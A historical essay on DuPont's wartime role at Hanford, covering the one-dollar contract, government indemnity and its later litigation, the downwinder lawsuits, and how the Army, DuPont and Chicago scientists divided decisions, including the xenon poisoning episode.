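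Refusing would also have been risky. DuPont depended heavily on government business during the war. Groves told its executives that the President, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff all considered the work of the utmost importance. Carpenter recalled that Secretary of War Henry Stimson practically told him at a later meeting in Washington that the war depended on DuPont. If the company had refused and the bomb had come late, it might have faced a worse scandal than the one over gunpowder. No surviving statement from DuPont gives this as a motive, but its executives could hardly have overlooked the risk.

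The one-dollar fee also had some use inside the project. The physicist Herbert Anderson, who helped build the first pile, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Meet DuPont* that academics tended to suspect big companies of always being out for profit. He pointed to the one-dollar contract as proof that DuPont had made no money from the work. A normal fee would have confirmed the suspicion that many of the Chicago scientists already had of DuPont.

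Knowledge is the hardest benefit to value. DuPont came out of the war with more experience of large nuclear reactors than any other company, and the government paid for all of it. But DuPont apparently had no plan to use that experience. A firm planning to enter the atomic business might have accepted the work for the experience alone, but it would probably also have fought for licenses and stayed at Hanford after the war, and DuPont did neither.

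The one-dollar fee is therefore weak evidence that companies will do dangerous government work out of patriotism alone. DuPont accepted during a world war, with the President's personal backing, its costs covered, and the government carrying the risk. Patriotism probably explains why DuPont agreed to do the work, but it explains much less about the terms.

### One dollar or 67 cents

Accounts differ on what DuPont received. Groves wrote that the government paid the entire dollar soon after Japan's surrender in 1945. Government auditors then objected because the contract's stated period had not ended, and the government asked DuPont to return 33 cents. According to Groves, the company's officers were amused.

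Groves wrote that government auditors asked DuPont to return 33 cents of its dollar, but he did not record whether it did, so it is not certain that the company ended up with 67 cents. The auditors' request is probably the origin of a popular story that DuPont collected only 67 cents because it finished Hanford early.

TIME gave a third version in 1950, reporting that the government had paid the dollar only the month before because terminating the contract had taken so long. Groves's account and TIME's could both be true if the government paid in 1945, took back some or all of the money after the audit, and settled the account in 1950, but neither mentions the other's payment. 1950 is the better date for the final settlement, because TIME was reporting a recent event, while Groves was writing years later and clearly enjoyed the anecdote. The 33-cent claim is still plausible, because Groves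 was in a position to know and auditors did check whether each payment matched the contract.

### Out in 1946 and back in 1950

DuPont was the only major operating contractor determined to withdraw after the war. It had told Groves from the beginning that it would leave, and it used its right to do so. By early 1946 Groves expected to run the atomic plants for some time, since Congress had not yet created a civilian agency. He negotiated extensions of the other major operating contracts through mid-1947, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office.

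Groves appealed again to the national welfare and the national defense, and Secretary of War Robert Patterson supported him. Carpenter agreed to stay until the end of October 1946 at the latest. The country still needed plutonium, but it was no longer at war, as it had been when the same appeal from Groves worked in 1942.

Groves considered Monsanto as a replacement but thought it too small, and turned to General Electric. General Electric hesitated, although Carpenter later remembered it as very anxious to take over Hanford. Its president, Charles Wilson, accepted only on 28 May 1946, citing the national interest, as DuPont had. He also wanted full repayment of costs, protection against liability, and the right to leave if the company, as sole judge, found the conditions imposed by the coming atomic energy law unacceptable. The government also agreed to build a laboratory at Knolls, near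 the company's home in Schenectady, New York, for General Electric to run. Unlike DuPont, General Electric wanted a future in atomic power. It took over Hanford by 1 September 1946 and kept some role there until 1968.

DuPont stayed out for four years, until the Atomic Energy Commission asked it in 1950 to build and run a plant at Savannah River, South Carolina, to make plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear weapons. Greenewalt, by then the company's president, told its 122,000 stockholders that DuPont had not wanted the job but had accepted it after assurances "from highest governmental sources" that the project was vital. As at Hanford, the government would pay all the costs and own all the patents, and DuPont would receive one dollar.

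According to TIME, DuPont was reluctant because it did not want to be called a merchant of death again and because it was defending itself against three federal antitrust suits that sought to break it up. The New York Times columnist Arthur Krock pointed out that the government was trying to make DuPont bigger and smaller at the same time. A profitable weapons contract would have helped the lawyers who argued that the company was too powerful, so DuPont had another reason to prefer working for one dollar.

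This time DuPont stayed for almost forty years, renewing the contract every five years. Despite the token fee, DuPont and the government still argued about money. In 1988, as DuPont prepared to leave Savannah River, it wanted to give its 6,500 employees there severance pay averaging about $11,500 each. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that DuPont insisted the 1950 contract required the Department of Energy to cover this along with DuPont's other costs. The disputed bill was about $75 million.

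## Who carried the risk: the government's promise to cover losses

DuPont could afford to work without a fee at Hanford because the government had indemnified it, promising to cover losses and claims that would otherwise fall on the company. Nobody could put a limit on the cost of an accident, which might have exceeded any fee the law allowed.

Repaying DuPont's costs did not solve this problem. Reimbursement covers what a contractor spends on the work, but outsiders can also make claims against the contractor, sometimes decades after its last invoice. Ordinary insurance would hardly have helped either, because an insurer would have had to learn the plant's secret purpose and set a premium for a kind of accident that had never happened.

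### What could go wrong at Hanford

The government, DuPont and the University of Chicago set out the dangers in the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (HAN-43508). It dates from September 1943, shortly before the formal contract replaced DuPont's letter contract, and ends with a signature line for each of the three. Much of it describes ways the plant could fail or kill people.

The most urgent danger was a loss of cooling. Each pile would produce 250,000 kilowatts of heat, and about 30,000 gallons of water a minute had to flow through narrow tubes to carry it away. Only about 400 gallons could be in the pile at once, because water absorbs neutrons and too much would stop the chain reaction. A sudden loss of water would therefore speed up the reaction just as the cooling failed.

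The memorandum considers an accident in which the water stops for a few seconds and the control rods and safety devices also fail. The water would begin to boil within three seconds, and the steam would push the remaining water out of the tubes. A mild steam explosion might help by knocking the uranium and graphite out of the spacing that the chain reaction needs. A stronger one would break the pile open and scatter its radioactive contents. If neither happened, the aluminum and uranium would melt and then vaporize, bursting the pile. The uranium vapor would catch fire in the air and form a cloud of radioactive smoke, which would kill or injure people until it had spread enough to become harmless.

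Tests suggested that this extreme case was unlikely, because the reaction seemed to slow down as the pile heated up. But a disaster could happen below uranium's melting point. The thin aluminum fuel jackets would melt at 1,200 degrees Fahrenheit and expose the uranium to the air. If even a small part of the 200 tons of uranium burned, it would set fire to 1,500 tons of graphite.

Other hazards came from normal operation. Dissolving the uranium to extract the plutonium would release radioactive gas, mainly xenon. Diluting one cubic foot of this gas enough to breathe safely would take a cube of air two miles on each side. The plant would also produce up to 25 million gallons of liquid waste a year, too radioactive to put in the river or the ground.

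DuPont planned two independently powered sets of pumps, emergency reservoirs, and safety rods that could enter the pile in 1.5 seconds. The layout put the piles six to seven miles apart, with no town of more than 1,000 people within twenty miles. These precautions made the plant slower to build and much more expensive, but the three parties still agreed that none of them could guarantee safety.

DuPont and the government also agreed that, because DuPont was working only for the war effort, its resources "cannot justly be placed in jeopardy." DuPont would work as safely as its judgment and the advice it received allowed, but it "does not accept responsibility for the results of its exercise of judgment" or for mistakes by its employees on the project. The government "has accepted this responsibility" and would hold DuPont harmless.

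The government's promise covered the plant failing to work as well as accidents. DuPont gave no assurance that the plant would work. The University of Chicago, which had done the research and reviewed DuPont's major technical decisions, did not guarantee that the plant would work or that it would be safe.

The long list of dangers probably had a legal purpose. If a pile exploded, the list would make it hard to accuse DuPont of hiding the risk, or the Army of giving a private company unlimited protection without good reason.

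### The President's initials

DuPont also wanted Roosevelt's approval, so at its request Vannevar Bush sent him a letter explaining how the United States had come to assume all responsibility for the unusual hazards of the work. Roosevelt initialed the letter and DuPont received a photostat, according to the Groves memoir excerpts on Isegoria. Some accounts mention a reserve fund for claims, but its amount and terms are unconfirmed, and the 1943 memorandum does not mention one.

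The initials had political value, since a later administration could hardly claim that Army officers had made the promise on their own. Their legal value was less certain, because a president can approve a promise to pay but only Congress can appropriate the money.

### The Morgantown clause and the Anti-Deficiency Act

The Anti-Deficiency Act protects Congress's control over spending. The version in force in 1940 barred federal departments from committing the government to future payments beyond what Congress had appropriated, unless another law authorized them. An unlimited indemnity could exceed any appropriation.

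DuPont discovered the problem through another of its wartime plants. On 28 November 1940 it had signed a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract to build and run a government-owned chemical works at Morgantown, West Virginia. The government agreed to hold the company harmless against loss, expense or damage "of any kind whatsoever" arising from the work. The only exception was if DuPont's corporate officers, or the managers in charge of the whole plant, failed to act in good faith or with their normal care.

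The government ended the contract in 1946. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency told DuPont that it proposed to make the site a priority for cleanup under CERCLA, a 1980 law that can make past operators pay for contamination. DuPont replied that the government had promised to cover such costs. DuPont and several other companies eventually agreed to investigate the site, and DuPont spent $1,322,334.83 on lawyers and consultants.

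When DuPont sued to recover this money, neither side could find the 1946 agreement that had ended the contract. Judge Turner (2002), in *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company, Inc. versus United States of America*, reconstructed the missing terms from standard forms and similar agreements. He concluded that the indemnity had survived and was broad enough to cover CERCLA costs. But he ruled that it was void under the Anti-Deficiency Act, because Congress had neither appropriated money for it nor authorized it by statute.

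DuPont had argued that the First War Powers Act of 1941 freed war contracts from such limits. Turner answered that Roosevelt had restored them in *Executive Order 9001*, which let departments sign contracts only within the amounts Congress had appropriated. In 1942 the Attorney General had considered unlimited indemnities valid, but Turner held that this opinion could not grant authority the order withheld. Turner disliked the result so much that he suggested DuPont seek relief through Congress.

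Less than three weeks before DuPont's defeat, a military contract appeals board had also refused, for the same reason, to enforce an indemnity given under the First War Powers Act, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2002). Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2003) attributed DuPont's defeat to a clause that was "too good."

DuPont won on appeal on 28 April 2004. In *E.I. Du Pont de Nemours and Company, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Michel (2004) relied on the Contract Settlement Act of 1944, which let agencies indemnify contractors when they settled terminated war contracts, regardless of other laws. He did not question Turner's reasoning about the Anti-Deficiency Act. He held that the government had ratified its 1940 promise by preserving the indemnity in the 1946 settlement, when it had the authority to make such a promise. The government also argued that nobody in 1946 could have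 imagined a law like CERCLA. Michel replied that a promise to cover expenses of any kind included unforeseeable ones.

In *Shell Oil Company v. United States*, a later case over aviation fuel, the Federal Circuit likewise required the government to reimburse wartime contractors for cleanup costs.

DuPont won in 2004 because of a law that Congress passed more than three years after the company signed the Morgantown contract. If Turner was right about the earlier law, DuPont spent most of the war relying on a promise that a court could have refused to enforce. The Hanford indemnity may have had the same weakness when DuPont signed in December 1942. One possible argument is that Roosevelt's initials strengthened it, because the First War Powers Act gave the President himself the power to lift contracting limits. These doubts make DuPont's wartime request for proof of the Army's authority look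 sensible.

### Price-Anderson

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 wrote nuclear indemnity into law. In *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, a study for a group of Energy Department contractors, Brown (2021) writes that the indemnities negotiated by the Manhattan District had varied and that each tier of contractors had to negotiate its own. The act authorized the government to indemnify its contractors, and anyone else who might be liable, against claims from the public after a nuclear incident. It set a limit of $500 million per incident, and a parallel system covered private reactor licensees. Congress made indemnity mandatory for Energy Department contractors in 1988. The limit for contractors is now about $16.6 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

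Even with statutory authority, the scope of the government's promise remained in dispute. Mallinckrodt Chemical Works had processed uranium for the government in Missouri, leaving radioactive residues. The government sold the residues in 1966, and some eventually reached another company, Cotter. People who blamed the material for illness and deaths sued Cotter, which spent about $15 million on its defense and a settlement, then asked the government to repay it under Mallinckrodt's indemnity. A lower court dismissed the claim because Cotter's handling of the material had too little to do with Mallinckrodt's contract. An appeals court revived the claim in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined the Justice Department's petition to review that decision, as Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Passes on US Challenge to Nuclear Indemnification Ruling* (2026) reported. An indemnity that the government gave one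 contractor in 1962 may therefore cover a company that bought the residues several sales later.

### The people downwind

In 1990 a federal study disclosed that Hanford had released large quantities of radioactive material since the 1940s. The main concern was iodine-131, which forms when uranium splits. It settled on pastures, where cows ate it and passed it into their milk. The thyroid concentrates iodine, so people who drank the milk, particularly children, were at risk of thyroid disease. An estimated 88 percent of Hanford's iodine releases occurred between 1944 and 1946, and DuPont ran the plant for most of that time.

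Sovereign immunity prevented residents from suing the federal government, according to The Seattle Times' *Hanford Legal Fees* (1992). They sued DuPont, General Electric and other contractors instead. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reported that the contractors' lawyers counted as many as 5,000 claimants at the peak, while the plaintiffs put the figure closer to 3,550.

The contractors argued that they should share the government's immunity because they had run the plant on its behalf. In 1988 the Supreme Court had recognized a similar defense for contractors that followed government specifications. The Ninth Circuit rejected the contractors' argument in *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008). It reasoned that Congress had designed Price-Anderson to compensate victims as well as protect contractors, and that victims would get nothing if indemnified companies could escape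 liability because they worked for the government.

The companies also pointed to the exposure limits that scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory had set during the war. The judges treated these as internal safety rules without the force of law. They upheld strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm from an abnormally dangerous activity even if it took all reasonable care. The government had agreed to limit the companies' liability by indemnifying them, and the judges cited this as evidence that the companies should have anticipated danger, which made it harder for them to deny responsibility.

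DuPont's patriotism did not exempt it either. The judges found it a close question but concluded that the contractors had no legal duty to run Hanford, even if they felt a patriotic one. They added that the government had relied on the contractors' expertise "and not vice versa." But DuPont had repeatedly warned during the war that it was inexperienced.

The plaintiffs still had to prove that Hanford's radiation had caused their illnesses. Six of them went to trial in 2005 as test cases. The jury awarded $227,508 and $317,251 to two people with thyroid cancer, rejected the claims of three people with an underactive thyroid, and could not agree on the sixth, who lost at a second trial. The Ninth Circuit later ordered a new trial for the three with an underactive thyroid because the trial judge had made errors in handling expert evidence.

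The scientific evidence made the plaintiffs' case difficult. Epidemiological studies had linked thyroid disease to doses of at least 100 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and none of the six plaintiffs had received that much. A federal study of people exposed as children found no increase in thyroid disease from the releases. According to the Arms Control Association, other scientists objected that the study had not properly accounted for the large uncertainty in the estimated doses.

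The last plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims in 2015, after 24 years (The Spokesman-Review, *Hanford downwinders legal battle is closing*). The settlements were confidential, so the total is unknown. An early offer that became public was $150,000 for thyroid cancer, $40,000 for an underactive thyroid and $10,000 for nodules, but only for people whose exposure exceeded certain levels. In one group settlement, the Energy Department agreed to pay nearly $800,000 to 139 plaintiffs (Law360, *DOE To Settle With 139 Manhattan Project Plaintiffs*), an average of less than $6,000 each.

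The government was responsible for any damages and also paid the contractors' lawyers, whose bills had passed $60 million by May 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). The plaintiffs' side later put the figure at $80 million in *Hanford Downwinders' Struggle for Justice*, an account published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The indemnity was therefore still protecting DuPont from these costs, as the company had wanted, more than half a century after it left Hanford.

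### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. DuPont's Morgantown clause did little to prevent it, because the exception applied only to senior people and the government still paid if a foreman was careless. Price-Anderson is more generous in one respect, because Congress has repeatedly refused to exclude even gross negligence or willful misconduct from coverage. In 1988, Congress instead strengthened civil and criminal penalties for contractors.

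The clearest evidence of moral hazard at Hanford comes from lawsuits against the contractors. In the 1990s The Spokesman-Review found that the Energy Department did little to oversee the defense lawyers, who charged up to $300 an hour, and that the contractors had no incentive to settle. The problem was wider than Hanford. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that between fiscal year 1995 and the third quarter of 2001 the department reimbursed contractors more than $290 million in litigation and settlement costs, while the contractors spent about $13 million of their own. A company paying its own lawyers would have had more reason to compare their fees with the cost of a settlement.

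It is harder to show that indemnity made anyone run the plant less safely. Without indemnity, the government might not have found a competent operator. Before the 1988 and 2005 renewals, Energy Department contractors told Congress that they would refuse the work without indemnity for nuclear accidents. Brown argues that the government would then have had to use its own employees or firms with too little money to pay damages. The contractors had an interest in saying this, as did Brown's clients, but DuPont's insistence on protection in 1942 supports their claim.

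Liability is also a weak incentive when the possible loss is more than the company could pay. Suppose a $5 million safety system would prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion accident. The expected loss is $10 million, so the system is worth buying. But a company with only $1 billion to lose would save itself an expected $1 million, so it would not buy the system on financial grounds alone. Indemnity reduces that saving to nothing, but the company already had far too little incentive to buy the system.

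Cost-plus contracts partly offset the problem because the government also pays for precautions. At Hanford, extra pumps and reservoirs cost DuPont nothing. Its engineers also had strong reasons to prevent an explosion, which could have killed their colleagues and stopped production. The safeguards in the 1943 memorandum suggest that DuPont took the danger seriously, although the company had an interest in looking cautious.

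Radioactive iodine, by contrast, harmed people slowly and outside the plant, and the public learned of the releases only in 1990. Iodine-131 decays quickly, so letting the uranium cool for longer before dissolving it reduced the release. But longer cooling also delayed the plutonium and often conflicted with government orders to increase production. General Electric, which was also indemnified, later asked for longer cooling times. The Atomic Energy Commission, which people living downwind could not sue, refused.

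## Who decided: Groves, his officers and the contractors

Controlling a bomb plant could mean setting its goal and budget, owning the plant and its product, making the technical choices, or vetoing them. At Hanford the government set the goal and owned everything. DuPont made most of the technical choices, and both the Army and the University of Chicago could veto them.

### From the President to the area engineers

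President Roosevelt set the goal. Bush and the chemist James Conant, his closest colleague on the uranium work, wrote a report on producing bomb material, which Bush sent to Roosevelt on 17 June 1942. Roosevelt approved it, as the Secretary of War, the Army's Chief of Staff and the Vice President already had. The Manhattan District's design history cites this report as the specific authority for designing the plutonium plant, although Groves did not choose the Hanford site until January 1943.

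The Military Policy Committee turned that approval into plans. Bush chaired it, Conant was his alternate, and a general and an admiral represented the armed services. Groves reported to the committee and carried out its decisions. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the committee made the main policy decisions on plutonium after hearing from Compton, a committee of civilian scientists, and the reviewers who had toured the laboratories in December 1942.

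Groves, the scientists and others, not Roosevelt or Secretary of War Stimson, made choices such as the one between plutonium and uranium-235, Nichols recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview* (1965). Roosevelt saw these choices only in a letter describing the plans. He and Stimson did control the money, however. The District usually had enough to cover its existing commitments and the cost of closing the project down, but not enough to finish it. In the spring of 1945 it was still asking for another $600 million or $800 million.

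The district engineer served under Groves. Marshall held the post until August 1943, when his deputy, Nichols, took over. Under the rules of 1944, Nichols could sign a contract of any size, but Groves had to approve any worth more than $5 million. One of Nichols's subordinates signed smaller contracts, and Nichols approved them. The District put few of its other decisions in writing. Nichols could remember only one written authorization for construction at Oak Ridge. It came about because contractors kept pressing him for more houses, and he had Groves forbid him to build any without Groves's written permission.

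An area engineer was the Army officer who represented the District at one site or contractor. Three dealt with the plutonium plant: Colonel Franklin Matthias at Hanford, Major W. L. Sapper at DuPont's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, and Captain A. V. Peterson at the University of Chicago. Matthias had unusual freedom because Hanford was too remote for daily reports to Oak Ridge. For example, Gosling writes that when local landowners took the Army to court over the price of their land, Matthias settled to save time.

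These officers supervised very large workforces. In June 1944 the project employed about 129,000 people, but only about 1,800 were in the military. Many of those were guards, clerks or laboratory staff, so the number supervising contractors was much smaller. In Sapper's Wilmington office, a single engineering section checked the plans for all of Hanford, with help from three consultants who represented Matthias.

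A group this small could not have directed the work in detail, and did not try to. Nichols explained that he and Groves looked for the person in each company whose orders nobody could contradict. If a contractor was too slow, they put pressure on that person and left the company's own managers to speed up the work. At Carbide this person was James Rafferty, whom they visited whenever Groves was in New York. At DuPont, Carpenter decided to take the job, and Nichols then dealt mainly with Roger Williams, who ran the project for the company, and with Williams's superior.

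At Hanford, Matthias worked with Gilbert Church, DuPont's construction manager. Groves had sent them west together to look for a site, partly to see whether they got along. When another DuPont manager called Groves to say the two were having a big argument, Groves replied that if they never argued, neither was "worth a damn", according to Manhattan Project Voices' *Colonel Franklin Matthias's Interview* (1986).

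### What ownership gave the Army

Because the government owned the materials, the Army controlled what went into the plant and what came out. DuPont's report on the uranium fuel, *The Metal Fabrication Program* (1945), explains that the Army alone was responsible for obtaining uranium. The metal's value did not appear in the contract negotiations or in Hanford's cost records. DuPont received cast blocks of uranium and made them into slugs, the short aluminum-covered cylinders that fueled the piles.

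DuPont's responsibility ended when it handed over the plutonium at Hanford. It had no part in deciding how to use the plutonium and told the government it had no opinion on whether it would work in a weapon. Military police then drove the plutonium to Los Alamos in Army ambulances, according to *Colonel Franklin Matthias's Interview* (Manhattan Project Voices, 1965).

### Recommend, concur, accept

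According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, DuPont recommended the process and the equipment, the University of Chicago agreed, and the government accepted. Chicago had to agree before DuPont acted on a major technical decision or began using an operating procedure.

The design work followed the same pattern. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago produced a preliminary design, and DuPont's engineers in Wilmington turned it into working drawings. Before construction, the laboratory formally approved every final drawing of process details, and the Army's area engineers in both cities approved it too. For supporting systems such as water and power, DuPont worked without the laboratory, and only the Wilmington area engineer had to approve the drawings.

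This procedure made up for what each party lacked. DuPont lacked nuclear physicists, Chicago had never built a factory, and the Army could not have designed the plant. The procedure also protected DuPont, which had refused responsibility for the results of its own judgment. If a pile failed, the company could show that the leading experts had agreed to the design.

The Army's acceptance was a weaker check on the physics. Sapper's office could tell whether a drawing was complete and whether the pumps were large enough, but it could hardly have found an error in a neutron calculation that both Chicago and DuPont had missed. The Army was better at settling disagreements between the two.

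### Moving the piles away from Oak Ridge

Carpenter objected to putting the plutonium plant at Oak Ridge, only about 20 miles from Knoxville. Some of the physicists were much less worried. Eugene Wigner, who led the theoretical group in Chicago, said the piles could safely stand on the Potomac near Washington.

Groves agreed with Carpenter. He worried that even a minor accident might interrupt aluminum production in the area or force the Army to evacuate the uranium plants. DuPont was also in a strong position because it had not yet accepted the job. On 14 December 1942, two days before its executive committee accepted, representatives of DuPont, the Metallurgical Laboratory, Bush's office and the War Department met in Wilmington to decide what the new site needed.

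They relied on the Chicago scientists for estimates of the danger. They wanted a manufacturing area of 12 by 16 miles, at least 25,000 gallons of water a minute and 100,000 kilowatts of electric power. No main railroad or public highway could pass within ten miles of the manufacturing areas, and no large town could be within twenty. Power was the hardest requirement to meet because war industries had already caused shortages in much of the country, so they looked toward the dams of the Pacific Northwest.

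After touring the West with Church and another DuPont engineer, Matthias told Groves by telephone on 1 January 1943 that Hanford was clearly the best site. Groves inspected it on 16 January and approved it, and Stimson authorized the land purchase on 8 February.

Carpenter had been able to start the move because DuPont could refuse to build near Knoxville. He needed the government to complete it, because only the government could take more than 400,000 acres from their owners.

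### From helium to water

A pile can produce heat only as fast as its coolant removes it. Helium's great advantage as a coolant was that it absorbs almost no neutrons. Water absorbs many more and also corrodes metal.

In November 1942 the Metallurgical Laboratory preferred helium as the coolant. DuPont's engineers also ranked it first, according to Gosling, followed by heavy water, liquid bismuth and ordinary water. Then Enrico Fermi, who had built the first pile, found that *k* was higher than expected. *k* is the ratio of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction to neutrons in the generation before, and it must be at least 1 for the reaction to continue. A higher *k* meant that a pile could lose some neutrons to water and still run.

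Wigner's group had favored water almost from the start and issued a detailed report on 9 January 1943. Greenewalt, who handled the technical side of the project for DuPont, worried that water might boil in some of the tubes, that the metal would corrode, and that the design left a margin of only one percent in *k*. But DuPont's helium design worried him more. The compressors might not be ready in time, and the pile needed a huge shell that could hold gas under pressure. Operators would also have to load and unload uranium without letting the gas escape. In a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *All design was governed by three rules* (2025), Groves gave the shell as a major reason for dropping helium.

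In late February Greenewalt reluctantly chose water, and Chicago concurred. The decision went against DuPont's ranking of three months earlier, so the company was willing to change its mind. Wigner's group had been right about water before DuPont was, but it could not impose its design and had to wait for Greenewalt to agree.

### Three piles, all the same

Participants in the December meeting had assumed six piles for planning purposes, but by 1943 the plan was for four. DuPont estimated that four piles would make about 600 grams of plutonium a day if they ran at 75 percent efficiency and the chemical plant recovered 80 percent of the metal.

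The government told DuPont that it needed plutonium in batches of about 15 to 18 kilograms. DuPont then drew up a tentative schedule of when one, two, three or four piles could complete each batch. After seeing it, the contracting officer ordered three. Under the schedule's assumptions, three piles would make 450 grams a day, or a batch every 33 to 40 days, compared with every 25 to 30 days for four piles. The government thus accepted waiting eight to ten more days per batch to avoid building a fourth pile.

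DuPont could calculate what each option would produce, but only the government knew how soon it needed the plutonium and how else it could use the labor and materials. The decision was also easy to reverse, because the site layout left room for five more piles.

The contract therefore specified a plant with three piles of a stated size but did not specify how much plutonium it had to produce. If the piles made less plutonium than expected, DuPont would still have delivered the plant the government ordered.

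The Army also had to decide whether the piles should be identical. DuPont wanted to build the same pile each time, while the scientists, according to Nichols, wanted each one to be different. DuPont asked him, "Do you want plutonium or you want to advance the art?" He wanted plutonium, and after a meeting that included Groves, the Army chose identical piles. This saved design work, but a serious flaw in one pile would probably be in all three.

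### Chicago against Wilmington

Many of the Chicago physicists resented DuPont's authority. They had invented the process, and Nichols thought they would have preferred to have DuPont working for them. Instead, as Hanford became more important, they came to serve mainly as DuPont's consultants, Gosling writes. DuPont asked the Army to limit their visits to Hanford because its staff wanted to get the plant running rather than spend time showing scientists around. Compton agreed and had to approve each trip.

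The two sides also disagreed about how much time to spend on precautions. The physicists feared that Germany might build a bomb first, so they saw every month DuPont spent on extra engineering as dangerous. They had assembled the first pile in a few weeks and could rebuild it if it did not work. The Hanford piles that DuPont's engineers were designing would be much harder to repair, because once a pile had run, its graphite and metal would be so radioactive that workers might have to wait months before changing anything inside. According to the 1943 memorandum, the whole pile might be useless if as few as 15 of the most important tubes failed.

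Both arguments were reasonable. If Germany was close to a bomb, a safer design that came six months late might be worthless. But the physicists would also lose time if they rushed a pile into operation and then had to abandon it.

The Chicago laboratory was sometimes more cautious than DuPont. It at first told the firms that shaped the uranium to store it in separate stacks of no more than five tons, in case a larger amount started a chain reaction. The firms found this a serious hardship, and DuPont asked the laboratory to reconsider. The laboratory ran a test and found no danger, and DuPont told the firms that the limit no longer applied.

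Relations with the chemists were also better. In the spring of 1943 DuPont pressed for a choice between two ways of extracting plutonium. Greenewalt picked the bismuth phosphate process, partly because the other one used corrosive chemicals. Seaborg saw little difference between them, according to Gosling, so he had little reason to object.

When the two sides could not agree, the Army stepped in. Nichols brought the people involved together and kept them talking until they settled the matter, and he rarely issued a formal ruling. They often gave way once they saw which side the Army favored. His account probably makes this sound smoother than it was, because he was an engineer who usually agreed with DuPont and he was speaking more than twenty years later.

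### The pile that stopped

The most famous of these disputes was over the number of fuel tubes. It mattered because of a danger that all three parties had already recognized. Splitting uranium leaves behind other radioactive elements, some of which absorb neutrons, and the 1943 memorandum warned that these might "poison" the pile quickly enough to reduce or even prevent plutonium production. Nobody knew how strong the effect would be. The memorandum proposed keeping the amount of water and aluminum in the pile very small, so that the pile would have some spare capacity to sustain the reaction.

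Chicago's design had about 1,500 tubes arranged in a rough circle on the face of a square block of graphite, which left the corners unused. Nichols recalled Greenewalt saying that if 1,500 was the right number, DuPont would put in 2,000, because it had never built anything without a factor of safety. Other accounts credit the extra tubes to George Graves, one of Greenewalt's colleagues. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist working with DuPont, had also been concerned about poisoning for some time.

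The scientists took the larger number as an insult to their calculations, according to Nichols, and some considered it a waste of time and money. The Army ruled in DuPont's favor. The memorandum of September 1943 still describes about 1,500 tubes, so the change may not have been final by then. The finished design had 2,004 tubes, about a third more.

Operators started the first production pile, the B pile, late on 26 September 1944. Within a few hours it reached about 9,000 kilowatts, more than any earlier pile but less than 4 percent of its planned power. Then the power began to fall. The operators pulled out the control rods, which absorb neutrons, to keep the reaction going, but by the evening of 27 September the pile had stopped. The next day it recovered without any repair, ran for a while and began to lose power again.

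Wheeler realized that the timing of the shutdown and recovery fitted a radioactive by-product that built up and then decayed. A water leak could have caused the shutdown but was unlikely to explain the recovery. The by-product was xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons far more strongly than any substance the physicists had known before. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, half of which turns into xenon-135 in a little under seven hours. Half of the xenon then decays in about nine hours.

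As the pile ran, iodine accumulated and turned into xenon, which absorbed more and more neutrons until the chain reaction stopped. The xenon then decayed until the reaction could start again. Earlier piles had not shown the problem clearly because they had run at lower power and made less xenon. Physicists at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago confirmed this explanation by running their own pile at full power long enough to see the same effect.

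DuPont solved the problem by loading uranium into the spare tubes in stages over the following months. The extra fuel produced more neutrons, which made up for those the xenon absorbed. The B pile produced its first plutonium in November, the second pile started in December and the third in February 1945. All three reached about their planned power early that year.

### Good judgment and good luck

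Nichols said that the extra tubes "turned out to save the whole Hanford project", but he had supported them, so he had some reason to overstate their importance. With only 1,500 tubes, the pile could probably still have run at lower power, which produces less xenon. But it would have made plutonium more slowly, and adding tubes to a radioactive pile would have been extremely difficult. The decision to include the extra tubes probably saved months.

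The episode is good evidence that the government benefited from hiring a contractor strong enough to disagree with the scientists. If DuPont had built only what Chicago drew, the corners would have stayed empty. But DuPont needed the Army to overrule the people who understood the physics best, and the Army did so because its officers were engineers who recognized an ordinary safety margin. Physicists also found the cause when the pile failed, and without them DuPont would have had the spare tubes but might not have known why it needed to fill them.

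The cost-plus contract also helped, because the government paid for the extra tubes as it did for other precautions. Under a fixed price, the tubes would have reduced DuPont's profit, and the company could have cited Chicago's lower number to justify leaving them out.

DuPont was lucky that its margin was large enough. Nobody knew how strongly xenon absorbed neutrons, so nobody had calculated that it would require about 500 more tubes. DuPont had added extra tubes as a general allowance for the unknown, and the square block happened to have space for them. If xenon had absorbed neutrons much more strongly, all 2,004 tubes might have been too few, and the same problem would have stopped all three piles because they were identical.

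It would also be misleading to judge DuPont's caution by its one famous success, because extra precautions are a kind of insurance, and most insurance looks wasteful afterward. The company designed equipment to remove dissolved gases from the cooling water in every pile area and a plant to remove minerals in one of them, but the Manhattan District found both unnecessary. The scientists made similar mistakes. DuPont spent a great deal of time and money meeting their demand for very straight tubes, but radiation later made the graphite swell and bent the tubes, and the piles could still run.

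### The same powers at K-25 and Los Alamos

At all three sites the government set the goal and owned the plant, but who made the technical choices varied. At K-25, Groves had to settle a dispute over the porous barrier that the process depended on. The Army had first planned Los Alamos as a military laboratory. Its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, led the technical work and answered directly to Groves.

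| Power | Hanford | K-25 | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and budget | Roosevelt and Stimson, then the Military Policy Committee and Groves | The same | The same |
| Owning the plant and product | The government | The government | The government |
| Making technical choices | DuPont, using Chicago's research | Kellex for the design, using Columbia's research; Carbide for operation | Oppenheimer and his scientists, with little involvement from the university |
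| Vetoing technical choices | Chicago for the process; the Army for everything | Groves and his officers | Groves |

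## Union Carbide and the divided work at Oak Ridge

At K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, the Army split design, construction and operation among different contractors, whereas DuPont handled all three alone at Hanford. The Army therefore had to do much more of the coordinating itself at K-25.
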